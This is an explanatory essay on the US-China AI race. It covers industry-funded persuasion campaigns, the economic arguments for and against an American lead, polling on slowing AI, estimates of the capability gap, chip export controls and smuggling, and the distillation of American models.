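Many Americans saw the urgency argument on Instagram or TikTok in the spring of 2026. The nonprofit Build American AI was paying influencers to promote it, according to The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian-language account of a *WIRED* investigation. In the campaign's first phase, lifestyle influencers praised American innovation. Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million Instagram followers, posted on 1 April that the country had to invest in American technology to remain a leader in innovation and job creation. The post was labelled as an advertisement but, according to *WIRED*, didn't name the sponsor, although the sponsor was named when The Insider checked later.

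In the second phase, marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video that presented Chinese technology as a threat to Americans' safety and wellbeing. In the suggested script, the speaker has just learned that China is trying hard to overtake the United States in AI. The speaker warns that if China succeeds, it could get their personal data and their children's, and take jobs that should be in America.

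Build American AI also bought ordinary online advertisements urging people to submit their contact details to help the American AI industry "beat China" and to "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home." By early March it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on them, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. The group then described the 500,000 or more people who had signed up as a grassroots movement. The advertisements cost roughly a dollar per supporter, and submitting an email address is weak evidence that someone holds a strong view.

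The group is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but can't give it to candidates. At its launch, Leading the Future promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to Fortune (2025). Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, traced $125 million of the money in Leading the Future's network to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's founders. OpenAI says it has no corporate ties to either group and has given them nothing.

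Less is known about who pays for Build American AI, because as a nonprofit it doesn't have to name its donors. Election records show that it had received $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025. According to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, its organisers planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring, and their main goal was to have Washington regulate AI instead of the states. An influencer's followers would not have guessed that goal from a video the group sponsored about their children's data.

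AI money also funds the other side. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for stricter rules and, as Transformer points out, presents itself as an opponent of "Big Tech". In the November 2026 midterms, groups linked to Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, ten of whom won. Leading the Future backed 48, of whom 41 won, many in safe seats.

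These results are weak evidence of whether voters accept the argument about China, because the two networks' election advertisements often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future paid for one that praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Trump's movement and another that called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior".

Some of the covert persuasion has come from China. In August 2026 the social network X said it had found about 200 accounts, probably Chinese, trying to turn Americans against data centres, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). In June OpenAI had banned China-linked accounts for using ChatGPT to write similar posts, including a batch that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. These campaigns don't seem to have had much effect, as Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) notes.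 Two hundred accounts can't explain why 43 cities voted in November to restrict data centres, but the campaigns do suggest that somebody in China would like American AI construction to slow down.

The claim about children's data in the influencers' script is partly true, since people who use a Chinese company's app send it what they type. But this happens whether or not China leads. The claim about jobs is harder to assess because it could rest on several different ideas. Three of them would give families a reason to care which country leads:

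- The profits and wages from making AI stay largely in the country that makes it.
- A leader in AI also gains an advantage in other industries.
- A country that depends on foreign AI is open to coercion.

Two others suggest that it matters less:

- The productivity gains go to whoever uses AI, wherever the developer is based.
- AI displaces workers whichever country leads.

### Profits and wages from making AI

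American AI companies pay salaries to American engineers, taxes to American governments and returns to American shareholders. If their customers moved to Chinese models, some of this money would go to China. Local builders and electricians would lose work too if the companies then cancelled data centres.

But most families earn nothing directly from the industry. AI companies employ few people relative to their revenue, and a data centre that takes thousands of workers to build needs far fewer to run. Falling share prices would spread the losses more widely, because many households own stocks through a pension or retirement account. Some of these households lost money on the day DeepSeek's model sent Nvidia's shares tumbling. But Nvidia's shares later rose well above their old price, so that day is a poor guide to how much households would lose from a lasting Chinese lead.

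American developers also wouldn't lose every customer if China led. American banks, hospitals and government agencies would have good reasons not to send their data to a Chinese company, and Congress could forbid some of them from doing so. An American developer with the second-best model could keep much of its American business. American developers can also lose sales to free Chinese models even while they lead, for instance when a business only needs to sort its emails.

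### Gains from using AI

A hospital that uses AI to write up patients' notes saves the same number of hours whether the model comes from California or from Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based. The saving may allow the hospital to treat more patients, raise pay or cut staff. The hospital decides how to use it, and most of the effects are local.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond measured such a gain among 5,172 customer support workers at a large software company in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). The company gradually gave the workers an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats with customers, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who were still waiting. The assistant raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by 15% on average. Newer and less skilled workers gained the most, while the best workers became slightly faster but gave slightly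 worse answers.

Most of those workers were in the Philippines, which had no part in building the model behind the assistant. Their employer got more work per paid hour. The study covers one company and one kind of job, so the 15% doesn't apply to a whole economy, but it shows that gains can reach workers and employers far from the developer.

A rough calculation shows why using AI may matter more to a country's income than making it. American output is a little over $30 trillion a year, so a 1% rise is worth about $300 billion, or about $2,300 per household if shared equally. If the leading American AI companies had a combined annualised revenue of $150 billion, that rise would be worth twice as much as their revenue. The $150 billion is a round number chosen for illustration. The revenue figures that private AI companies release are unaudited and are usually a recent month's sales multiplied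 by 12.

The comparison doesn't count the chipmakers, cloud companies and builders who depend on AI companies for business. AI companies' revenue also isn't all national income, because some of it pays foreign suppliers, such as the factories in Taiwan that make most advanced chips. That revenue is growing fast and could pass $300 billion. The 1% is an assumption rather than a forecast, and households might not share the gain equally, since shareholders might receive most of it.

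The calculation also assumes that Americans would use AI equally well whichever country led, which might not be true if the best Chinese models were unavailable to them or too risky to use. Suppose each year of progress in AI adds 0.5% to American output, and Americans had to use models eight months behind the best. Output would then be about 0.33% lower than with the best models (0.5% × 8/12), a loss of about $100 billion a year for as long as the gap lasted. A deliberate American slowdown that delayed new models by eight months would cost the same, even if China gained nothing from it.

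The true figure is probably lower, because the calculation assumes that every business starts using a new model on the day it comes out. A company that takes three years to change its software, train its staff and reorganise its work loses little by having a model that is eight months old. It would gain much more by finishing these changes in two years.

### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has turned this point into a theory of how countries rise. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the most important thing about a general-purpose technology is how widely a country uses it. Such technologies, like the steam engine, electricity and the computer, keep improving and have uses across the whole economy. They take decades to spread because businesses have to redesign their work around them and find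 people who know how to do that.

The older view, which Ding calls the leading-sector account, is that a country rises by being first to dominate an important new industry. It earns very high profits while rivals catch up, and uses those profits to pull ahead. People who tell American families that "who wins AI wins" assume something like this.

Ding tests the two theories against three industrial revolutions. In the late 19th century, Germany had the best chemists and dominated the chemical industry. But the United States became the leading industrial power, and Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through many industries, from sewing machines to bicycles and cars. A century later, Japan was ahead in consumer electronics and in important types of computer chips. Many people expected it to overtake the United States, but it never did. American businesses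 made wider use of computers, including outside the electronics industry.

Ding argues that a large supply of ordinary engineers matters more than a few brilliant inventors. He attributes the American advantage in the 19th century to the many colleges that trained mechanical engineers in standard methods, rather than to better scientific research. Applied to AI, his argument would support spending on community colleges, workplace training and technical help for small businesses. Two-thirds of Americans support creating workplace programmes to teach people to use AI, according to Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a survey of 3,152 adults. If Ding is right, a child who will enter the workforce in the 2030s has more to gain from such training than from an American company releasing the best model a few months before a Chinese company does.

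Under Ding's theory, China could still pose a threat if it spread AI through its economy faster than the United States did, which is one of Anthropic's fears for 2028. Ding has argued elsewhere that China is worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them, but that could change. His theory also gives opponents of regulation a reasonable argument, because a confusing set of state laws might discourage businesses from using AI. It gives them much less reason to oppose pacing (deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than possible), since businesses could keep adopting existing models.

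Critics of Ding's view can reply that AI differs from earlier technologies in three ways. It may spread much faster, because a business can start using a new model over the internet without building a factory. AI agents might also do much of the work of introducing AI, so a shortage of engineers would hold a country back less. And a developer can keep its best model for itself. A Chinese company with a very capable model could use it only in China, or sell access to Chinese businesses first, whereas Germany couldn't stop Americans from using machine tools that Americans had made themselves.

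The reply about withholding would matter most if recursive self-improvement gave the leading country a model that was years ahead. Its companies could then design better drugs, batteries or factories than anyone else, and a country with excellent technical colleges might still fall behind. If the lead stays at a few months, Ding's history is a better guide, because businesses take longer than a few months to make full use of a new model.

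### Leadership in other industries

A lead in AI could help the rest of a country's economy as well as its AI companies. People who build frontier models sometimes leave to start other companies, and they tend to stay near their former colleagues and investors. Developers who buy huge numbers of chips give chip designers money and feedback for the next generation. A drug company that works closely with an AI developer may get a model suited to its research before its foreign competitors do. The United States gained similar benefits from leading on the internet, becoming home to the largest search, social media and cloud companies.

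But knowledge also spreads to other countries. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and every Chinese developer of such models now builds on it. If the benefits of American research reach other countries within months, that research gives American companies in other industries only a short head start.

An industry can also lose to Chinese competitors that have no technological lead. Economists including David Autor and Daron Acemoglu estimated that growing competition from Chinese imports eliminated 2 million to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. China was well behind American technology in most fields then, and it won customers mainly through low costs and a huge expansion of its factories. Many of the American towns that lost factories had not recovered years later.

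That history is a good reason for factory workers to worry about Chinese competition, but it is weak evidence that a better American chatbot would prevent that competition. A Chinese carmaker that uses adequate AI throughout its factories could undercut an American one that has a better model but hardly uses it.

### Dependence and coercion

In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earth metals, which manufacturers need for magnets in motors and many other products. Some carmakers had to stop production for lack of parts. If American companies came to rely on Chinese AI for accounting, customer service and software, Beijing could likewise threaten to cut them off during a dispute over trade or Taiwan.

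The danger of losing access to a Chinese model depends on how a company uses it. A company that reaches the model over the internet can be cut off within minutes. If it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it would only stop receiving newer versions, because Beijing can't take back a file the company has already downloaded.

The quality of the alternatives also limits how much pressure China could apply. Chinese rare earths had no quick substitute, because new mines and refineries take years to build. A business can usually switch AI models much faster, although it may have to retest and adjust its software. If American models were eight months behind, losing access to Chinese ones would set American companies back about eight months. This would be expensive and annoying, but few companies would have to close.

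The United States needs capable AI companies of its own to protect itself against coercion, but they don't have to lead. The country would be much more exposed if those companies went out of business, for instance because subsidised Chinese models pushed prices too low for them to survive. To guard against this, the government could require power companies and hospitals to keep an American model ready as a backup, which would cost far less than spending whatever it takes to stay ahead.

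Other countries face the same problem with the United States. American companies and officials already decide who may use the best American models. Anthropic, for example, turns away Chinese-owned firms. An American lead gives Washington a way to coerce other countries, which is one reason officials value the lead, but that power is unlikely to change an American family's income much.

### Jobs that AI replaces

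An employer deciding whether to replace a worker with AI compares the cost and quality of their work, and the nationality of the AI's developer matters little. If AI becomes able to do most of what a junior accountant does, that job is at risk whether the United States or China leads. American leadership could bring the losses sooner if American companies get the best models first and adopt them quickly.

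Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a Bentley University-Gallup survey from 2026 in which 79% of Americans said AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 62% to 75%, while the share who expected AI to create jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 53% of Americans polled in June feared AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. These polls measure people's fears, not actual job losses, and frequent news about layoffs may have influenced the answers.

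Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard measured the effects of chatbots on workers in Denmark, a country that uses AI widely but builds no frontier models. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI might be expected to change, including accounting, teaching and software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average. But the researchers found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

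The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI systems could carry out long tasks on their own, so they don't rule out larger effects since then, particularly on young people looking for a first job, whom employers can choose not to hire. But they do show that little of a productivity gain may reach workers' pay, even where most employers encourage them to use AI.

Neither the Danish study nor the customer support study measures how a Chinese lead in AI would affect American workers. Researchers would have to compare similar workers with and without a Chinese lead, and China has not yet led. An advertiser who says Chinese leadership would take American jobs is making a prediction that studies of AI's effect on employment can't confirm.

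Leadership could still matter in one way to people who lose their jobs. If AI shifts income from wages to the owners of AI companies, the American government can tax those owners more easily when the companies are American. It could use the money to retrain workers or support their families. If the profits went to Chinese companies, Americans might lose both the wages and the taxes. This is probably the best economic argument for keeping the lead, but it works only if Congress taxes the profits and spends the money on the people who lost out. The advertisements that promised to keep jobs "here at home" did not propose this.

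### What Americans think about the pace of AI

Americans worry more about AI moving too fast than about China winning. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted high priority for protecting workers. Slightly under half wanted it for competing with China.

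Americans differ by party and age on how important it is for the United States to lead in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a survey of 3,488 adults in June, reports that 43% thought it extremely or very important, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% held this view, compared with only 26% of those under 30, who will spend far longer working alongside AI. Young adults are also more likely to see the technology as harmful. According to Gallup, nearly half of those under 30 think it does more harm than good, compared with 39% of all adults.

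Americans also disagree about which country is ahead in AI. Pew found that 36% thought China was more advanced, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought they were about equal, and a third weren't sure. Most specialists put the United States ahead.

Support for regulation is broad and predates the warnings of autumn 2026. In August 2025, 68% of Americans wanted the government to regulate AI for public safety and 61% for economic stability, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports that in a survey from early 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and only 8% said it had done too much.

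By September the question of a slowdown was in the news. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults found that 55% thought slowing down AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The rest weren't sure or didn't answer.

### How wording changes the answers

When pollsters ask about safety and competition separately, most people want both. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). In a CBS News poll of 2,051 adults in September 2026, most respondents wanted AI development to slow down, yet most also thought that the United States had to develop AI faster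 than China (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). The United States could do both only if China also slowed down or the American lead was large enough to allow it.

The choice of answer scale can make opinion look more divided than it is. In Pew's survey, 43% said that American leadership in AI was very important, and another 34% said it was "somewhat" important. Together they make 77%, close to Gallup's 79%. A campaigner could therefore cite the Pew survey to say either that three-quarters of Americans care about leading in AI or that fewer than half think it very important.

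Some pollsters make people choose, which tests the urgency argument better. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that Fox News did this in December 2025. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that Change Research, a polling company, did the same in an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters that explicitly mentioned China. A 2024 poll published by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, framed the choice as between two dangers.

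| Source | Date | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| America's New Majority Project | 2024 | Greater risk to Americans' safety: the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI, or rapid AI development in the US | More people chose Chinese leadership, but not a majority |
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup) | 2025 | Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% for keeping the rules |
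| Balara (Fox News) | December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 8 in 10 to 2 in 10 for careful development |
| Swartz (Change Research) | April 2026 | Whether to have stricter rules even if the US might give up its lead to China | A majority for stricter rules |
| The Straits Times (Reuters/Ipsos) | September 2026 | Developing AI safely and responsibly, or staying ahead of the rest of the world | 73% to 23% for safe development |

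Fear of China came out ahead in only one poll, which named the Chinese Communist Party and asked which danger was greater. The other polls asked what the United States should do, and described the cautious option in words few people would object to, such as "safely and responsibly" or "careful". Someone can think a Chinese lead is the greater danger and still want AI companies to be careful. Even America's New Majority Project, which concluded that the threat from China can weaken support for restrictions, found that only a minority wanted rapid development.

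The Change Research result is harder to attribute to friendly wording, because the poll described the downside of regulation in the terms its opponents use, and more Republicans still supported regulation than opposed it. But "potentially" giving up a lead sounds less frightening than the blackouts or lost jobs that officials and advertisers describe. In Change Research's earlier poll, in March 2025, a majority also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's development of AI.

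Poll results also depend on how many options people are given. When the university pollster Quinnipiac offered four choices in September 2026, 47% wanted to slow down the development of powerful AI, 30% wanted to pause it until its safety could be assessed, 14% wanted the current pace and 5% wanted a faster one, according to Sada El-Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic-language report of the poll. In total, 77% wanted a slowdown or a pause, compared with the 55% who told Reuters/Ipsos in the same month that slowing down would be good. Quinnipiac's question included a reason for going slower, which probably raised its total. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety before staying ahead, and 69% thought it important to keep competing with China.

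None of these questions specified how long a slowdown would last, how much of its lead the US would lose, or whether China would slow down too. People who want AI companies to wait two months for safety tests might oppose a two-year moratorium. And for the 36% of Americans who believe China is already ahead, a question about giving up the lead concerns something they think the US has already lost.

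## How large is the American lead, and how do Chinese developers narrow it?

The best Chinese models were roughly three to nine months behind the best American ones in late 2026, depending on who measured the gap and how. American developers have a much larger lead in computing power. Chinese developers make up part of the difference through fast following, which means progressing more cheaply by learning from a leader's published, copied or stolen work. They also buy, rent and smuggle American chips.

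### How researchers measure the gap

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines models' results on many tests into a single score. It then takes the best Chinese score at a given time and checks how much earlier an American model reached it. Between 2023 and December 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

The scores are uncertain. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 152, with an Epoch range of 149 to 157, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 145, with a range of 141 to 147. The American model was very probably ahead, by somewhere between 2 and 16 points.

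Epoch separately estimated that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to the late November 2026 Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article also cites an estimate by Mozilla, the developer of Firefox, that open-weight models in general were three to six months behind in September.

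The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It tested only hacking tasks. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* treated the result as a finding about AI in general, and quoted a technology executive who predicted that the gap would soon disappear, which two measurements from one field can't support.

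By November the gap seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware suggested the American lead could reach nine months as new restrictions on chips and distillation took effect. On an index from the company Artificial Analysis, the best public American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47. Part of that difference came from a recent change in the tests, which slightly lowered the Chinese models' relative position.

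### What these measures can miss

All of these estimates are backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 contrasts them with the forward-looking gap, or how long Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model. The two can differ a lot. A Chinese model may match the best American model from seven months ago, but if American progress since then took more chips than Chinese developers can get, they will need more than seven months to match it. The forward-looking gap is more useful for policy, but it is a forecast, so people usually quote the backward-looking one.

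Developers also release new models every few weeks or months, so an estimate of the gap made the day after a big Chinese release will be very different from one made the day after an American release.

Release dates probably make the American lead look shorter than it is. OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before release, while some evidence suggests that Chinese developers rush theirs out. The ChinaTalk article on a slowdown adds about two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate for this reason. That adjustment is one person's estimate, and it could become less accurate, since Anthropic reports that Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models to themselves too.

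Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, can also mislead. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped a popular coding leaderboard within hours of its launch. That same month, British and American government testers found it far behind the best American models at attacking software. Both results can be right because they measure different skills. Developers can also train models for the kinds of questions used in well-known tests, so a model's scores may overstate how well it handles unfamiliar work.

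### Computing power

More compute lets a developer train larger models, run more experiments and serve more customers. But each step up in ability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a huge advantage in chips produces a much smaller lead in time.

Published estimates of the American advantage in compute range from about fivefold to 16-fold. The highest comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. As ChinaTalk describes it, the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips the Chinese developers rent abroad. 80,000 Hours gives the same number as a ratio between the two countries, which is a different comparison because many AI chips in both countries belong to companies that don't build frontier models.

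Anthropic's ratio of 11 to one, which compares the United States as a whole with China's AI sector, is a projection that assumes tighter controls, while the Institute for Progress ratio is for the present. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog post, used ten to one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used five to one, based on reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025 and its own estimate that sanctions had made compute about 60% more expensive for them.

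Counting only the chips inside China can make the American advantage look considerably larger than it is, because Chinese developers have also trained models on rented chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. If the United States succeeds in stopping the rentals, the counts with and without rented chips will converge.

China can't yet replace American chips with its own. An analysis cited by Anthropic estimated that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. That percentage can fall even while Huawei's output grows, because Nvidia's is growing faster. The comparison covers only new chips from one company on each side, so it doesn't measure each country's total compute. For example, it leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which would widen the American advantage.

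Huawei's main problem is manufacturing. Chinese factories don't have the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the smallest circuits, and they can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Making these machines and this memory takes equipment and skills concentrated in the United States and allied countries, and governments can restrict the equipment.

A rival with much less compute can still build one very good model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that export controls have more effect on a whole AI industry than on a single training run. A Chinese company can put most of its chips into training one model, but that leaves fewer for experiments and customers. The shortage may therefore slow its research and worsen its service before it lowers its test scores.

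### Legal chip sales

Some American AI chips go to China legally. In January 2026 the Commerce Department adopted a rule allowing case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200, which is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips and further behind the Vera Rubin chips that Nvidia now sells. Buyers have to screen their own customers, and an independent US tester has to check the product, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). China can receive at most half as many H200s as American customers buy, and the US government takes up to 25% of the revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

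Companies asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and the department approved licences for 879,868. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published these numbers in November 2026, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Some of the approved buyers are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, although some of those were added only after they had been approved.

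It isn't clear how many of the licensed chips reached China. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December that Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China. It had still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Smugglers can buy chips through a company in a third country and send them on to China. Nobody files customs records for this trade, so its size is very uncertain. The best-known allegation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company. American officials have been investigating it for possible export violations, according to Eastland. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was no evidence of such exports, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Affair Scandal as Shares Plunge*, which draws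 on the Associated Press.

The main proposal against smuggling is to make chips report their location. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But in late November Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to install its software, which can track the location of chips for government audits.

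Renting AI chips abroad was simpler than smuggling them into China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of AI chips after Washington restricted sales to China. Chinese companies couldn't buy the best chips, but they seemed free to use them over the internet in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department now maintains that this has been illegal since 2023, though few companies seem to have understood the earlier rule that way.

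In November 2026 the department issued a rule to stop large rentals. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and linked data centres count as one. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company that reports how it uses the chips.

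The rule also covers customers who train models on a Chinese company's behalf, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre won't identify its customers, the supplier has to assume the rule covers them. Enforcement will therefore depend heavily on how honestly data centres in a dozen countries check who is paying them.

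Existing providers have until about mid-February 2027, a 90-day period, to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The full effect can't appear before then, but there were early signs in November. Reuters reported that Z.ai had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and Bloomberg reported that data centres in the region had spare capacity. Tom's Hardware summarises both reports.

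The Commerce Department limits how many chips a Chinese company may rent from one foreign data centre without a licence, yet it approved more than 1,000 times that number for direct sale to China. Even if many of the approved chips were weaker models, delivering them all would have given Chinese developers a great deal of compute.

### The dispute over selling chips

Supporters and opponents of chip sales to China both say they are protecting American leadership. The Trump administration argues that the chips it allows are generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). Sales also bring in money that American chipmakers can spend on research. If Chinese developers keep writing their software for Nvidia chips, Huawei will find it harder to attract them.

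Opponents of unrestricted chip sales to China point to its shortage of compute. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that if Nvidia sold its chips freely to the Chinese Communist Party, China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race", according to Nextgov. Mast wrote the AI Overwatch Act to give Congress more power over these sales. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and endorsed a post saying it would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States against China, according to ArcaMax. Mast replied that the bill supported what Trump was already doing to keep the best chips from China.

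The case for selling American chips to China depends on whether they replace Chinese chips or add to them. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of American chips "huge, really huge" and rejected the idea that imports would slow China's efforts to make its own. Anthropic supports controls and chose the quotation, but the manufacturing problems also suggest that imports add to the total. If Huawei can't make enough chips for its customers, an imported Nvidia chip mostly adds to China's supply. Beijing also launched its main programmes to build a domestic chip industry before the controls existed, so it would probably continue them whatever sales Washington allowed.

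The strongest argument for selling American chips to China is that withholding them pushes Chinese developers to write software for Huawei's chips instead. DeepSeek is already rewriting its software libraries to run on them, according to Tom's Hardware. After that work is done, developers have less reason to return to Nvidia, and Huawei gains demanding customers who help it improve. That could reduce American influence in the 2030s. But selling chips now would give Chinese developers more compute immediately, so the long-term risk is not evidence that sales would protect an American lead measured in months.

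A third view is that neither side is really talking about safety. Wilkins (2026), in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, argues that Washington uses the language of national security to protect American economic dominance. He cites a 2025 congressional report that openly states that the United States has tried to keep its lead in chips while slowing China's development. The report supports his claim about the economic motive. But a government can want both profits and security, and a chip's possible military uses don't depend on why an official wants to restrict it.

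A scandal in November 2026 moved Congress towards the opponents of chip sales to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the best-known advocate of those sales, resigned after reports of affairs, including one with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. The Justice Department had not reached a conclusion about her when he resigned, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026). Huang returned to his job 11 days later. By then, House Speaker Mike Johnson had described a growing consensus for limits on chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

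In early December congressional leaders agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century but had not yet passed in 2026. Eastland describes their main provisions:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require the tracking of exported chips.
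- The Match Act would limit sales of chipmaking equipment by foreign companies such as ASML, after talks with allied governments. Companies would need American permission to service restricted machines already in China.

### Distillation

Chinese developers can learn from American models even under a chip ban. American developers now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many ways to solve a problem and learns from the attempts that work. This takes a lot of compute because many attempts fail. A developer that distils a finished model can train directly on its successful answers and skip most of the failures.

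DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Developers everywhere use this technique, called distillation, to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. In February 2026 Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Mahmood's (2026) testimony to a House committee, *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*. Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million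 messages in five months. Both counts are Anthropic's own, and several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

Mahmood also argues that the gap itself is evidence of copying, which would naturally keep Chinese models a steady few months behind, while independent research would be very unlikely to do so. But Epoch's range of four to 14 months isn't very steady, and other kinds of fast following, such as reading published research, could also produce a regular delay.

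Some Chinese developers need distillation more than others. Interconnected, a newsletter about technology and China, argues that independent start-ups distil because they lack data, while large technology companies can draw on data from their own products. It observed that Anthropic hadn't publicly caught any of the large companies distilling. In September, however, Anthropic accused one of the largest, according to ChinaTalk. The start-ups would probably still lose more if distillation became impossible.

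American developers have begun to make copying harder. Anthropic and OpenAI hide the full reasoning their models produce while working on a problem, and use software to detect suspicious requests. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data, and it expects the measures to cost it perhaps 5% to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. In an April memo, the White House promised to share information about distillation with American companies and help them coordinate their defences, according to Security Management, a trade magazine.

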